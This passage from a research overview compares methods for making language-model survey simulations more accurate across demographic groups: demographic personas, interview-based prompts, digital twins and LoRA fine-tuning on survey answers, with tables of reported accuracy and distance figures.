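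The method worked well only with answers from the same survey. Lee and colleagues built personas from 80 per cent of the General Social Survey's questions and the recorded demographics, then predicted the answers to the rest. In three splits of the questions, the distance was 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for personas based on a single attribute. The advantage was especially large for the groups with the fewest participants, which is rare evidence that a remedy can help groups that surveys cover poorly. However, real members of those groups had already answered most of the survey. The test also covered only groups defined by one attribute, so it does not show whether Black women, for example, would benefit as much as Black people or women overall.

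### Interviews

Interviews are far more expensive. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated some of them two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 imitated each participant. The table shows how often it chose the same answer as the participant on the General Social Survey.

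| Information in the prompt | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4 |
| A short self-description | 59.7 |
| Interview | 69.4 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |

The sample's most common answer would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, so demographics added about one percentage point. The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, which is a realistic upper limit on accuracy. The researchers removed the questions that closely overlapped with the interview so that the model could not look up the answers there.

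The combined prompt also reduced flattening and stereotyping. It restored 57 per cent of the variation in answers that was missing with demographic prompts, and removed 60 per cent of the excess correlation between attitudes and political ideology. These figures are for the whole sample, so they do not show how much the worst-served groups gained. The extra information did not improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money, where the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the combined prompt.

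Longer interviews do not always make a model's predictions about a person more accurate. In HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and other institutions, models used interviews with 54 people to predict their views on universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy in new hypothetical situations from 39.8 to 63.1 per cent. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B fell from 61.8 to 59.0 per cent as the number of interview rounds grew. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 68.6 per cent, while people matched their own earlier answers 85.7 per cent of the time two weeks later.

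### Digital twins

The main evidence against rich personas comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025), which has since appeared in *Science Advances* (InternetUA, *Цифрові двійники ШІ*, September 2026). Peng and colleagues created digital twins by giving GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the participants and compared people's answers with those of their twins on 164 outcomes.

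| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, model's answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, while correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher. The full profile improved only the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two similar people who answer 2 and 4. A demographic persona might predict 3 for both, while a full profile might predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are off by one point on average, but only the second puts the people in the right order.

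The extra information did not close the representation gaps. The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, and their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographic personas than to those of the real people. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, but two prompts to the same model tend to produce similar answers regardless. The lower accuracy for people with less education or lower incomes is stronger evidence of a problem.

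The types of question may explain much of the conflict with the interview study. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes related to what people discuss when they describe their lives, while the twins had to respond to unfamiliar material, such as hiring algorithms and articles they might share. Park and colleagues likewise found no improvement in their economic games, the part of their study furthest from an attitude survey. The studies also score answers differently. One counts exact matches, and the other gives credit for near misses, so even random answers reach 0.629. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-4.1, but Peng and colleagues got no better results overall with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A rich persona thus seems most useful for predicting attitudes close to ones the person has already described.

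### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A cheap form called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W, it is:

W' = W + (α/r) × B × A

A and B are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and r is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

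Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss given above. With this loss, a model trained on a group's real distribution of answers learns to reproduce it, but a model trained only on the group's most common answer learns to give that answer every time. If a group splits 40, 35 and 25 per cent over three options, training only on the most common answer would leave out the views of 60 per cent of its members. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on the most common answers, so their method could worsen flattening even where it corrects the average.

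Suh and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in SubPOP, which trains models to predict a group's full distribution of answers. Lee and colleagues class SubPOP as a method that needs human data from the field it is meant to predict. Researchers who want to apply such a model to a new survey or group should therefore test it on entire surveys and groups held out of training.

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested their models on an unseen question and on other groups. For Bielik 11B and Qwen3 4B, they picked the five personas whose answers about the importance of God were clearly furthest from those of real people. All five were American for Bielik and Chinese for Qwen. They then trained each model on these groups' answers to about 200 or more non-religious questions and asked about God again. The table shows the average change in the Earth Mover's Distance, where a negative change is an improvement.

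| Model | Personas | Number | Change in distance | Personas improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | Americans used in training | 5 | −0.058 | 5 |
| Bielik 11B | Other Americans | 12 | +0.008 | 6 |
| Bielik 11B | Slovaks | 23 | −0.032 | 20 |
| Bielik 11B | Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | 3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Chinese used in training | 5 | +0.082 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B | Other Chinese | 18 | +0.085 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Slovaks | 23 | −0.001 | 9 |
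| Qwen3 4B | Americans | 17 | −0.047 | 15 |

The training helped Bielik's five target groups on a topic it had not covered, although other Americans gained nothing on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele think the model learned to give higher answers for every persona. That moved its answers closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks but further from those of the Chinese participants, most of whom said God was unimportant to them. After training, Bielik's five worst-served personas were all Chinese and aged 50 or over. The highest distance among the worst five rose from 0.365 before training to 0.439 afterwards.

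In Qwen, the training made the answers worse for the groups it was meant to help. Qwen's small size may be one reason, but it also started with much larger errors. Averaged over all 63 personas, the distance rose by about 0.013 in Bielik and 0.018 in Qwen.

The 58 personas outside the training set showed no significant overall change in either model, because gains in some countries offset losses in others. These losses were visible only in the breakdown by country. The improvement for Bielik's five target personas was significant, but they share a country, a survey question and a training run, so they are far from five independent tests.

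Park and colleagues provide better evidence about people not included in training. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on some participants' answers to the target questions and tested it on other participants. When the prompt included interviews and survey answers, this training raised accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, the highest of any method in the study. With only demographics, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2 per cent, so training did not make up for the missing personal information. Decision trees, a much simpler statistical method, reached 72.6 per cent using demographics and other survey answers. A researcher who already has such data should try a simple statistical model before paying for a language model.

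### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | First remedy to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The question has a correct answer and the attribute is irrelevant | Leave the attribute out | Whether names, dialect or earlier messages still change the answer |
| The model puts the groups in the right order but is too certain | Temperature calibration | The loss for each group on new questions |
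| The persona has stereotyped wording, but the application needs a persona | An interview or name format | Marked words, refusals and, if possible, comparison with real texts |
| The same people have already answered related questions | Put their answers or interviews in the prompt | Whether this beats demographics alone and a simple statistical model |
| Many people have answered similar questions | Fine-tune on full distributions | Every group, including those outside the training data |
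| Nobody has collected data from the group | Ask members of the group | How many answered and how they were chosen |

Researchers should judge any remedy by the lowest group score as well as the average. They should recalculate the scores for all groups after applying the remedy, because a different group may now have the lowest score. In a survey simulation, the spread of answers within each group should also move closer to the spread of human answers.

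Most remedies that improved survey simulation needed answers from real people, so they are least useful for the groups that most need them, such as those with too few survey participants to check the result. Lee and colleagues advise against replacing real data collection with personas from unrelated data. They also warn that simulated answers can look plausible but be far from a group's actual opinions. The large errors that Smith and colleagues at Pew found for some groups support this warning.

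Asking people may also take fewer participants than researchers expect. The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues note that this is about as inaccurate as a random sample of ten people. A random sample of 50 would typically miss by 0.14. Members of a small group are hard to sample at random, and a badly chosen 50 could miss by more. But if a decision depends on what the group thinks, a researcher can use the model to draft and pilot the questions, then ask the group itself.
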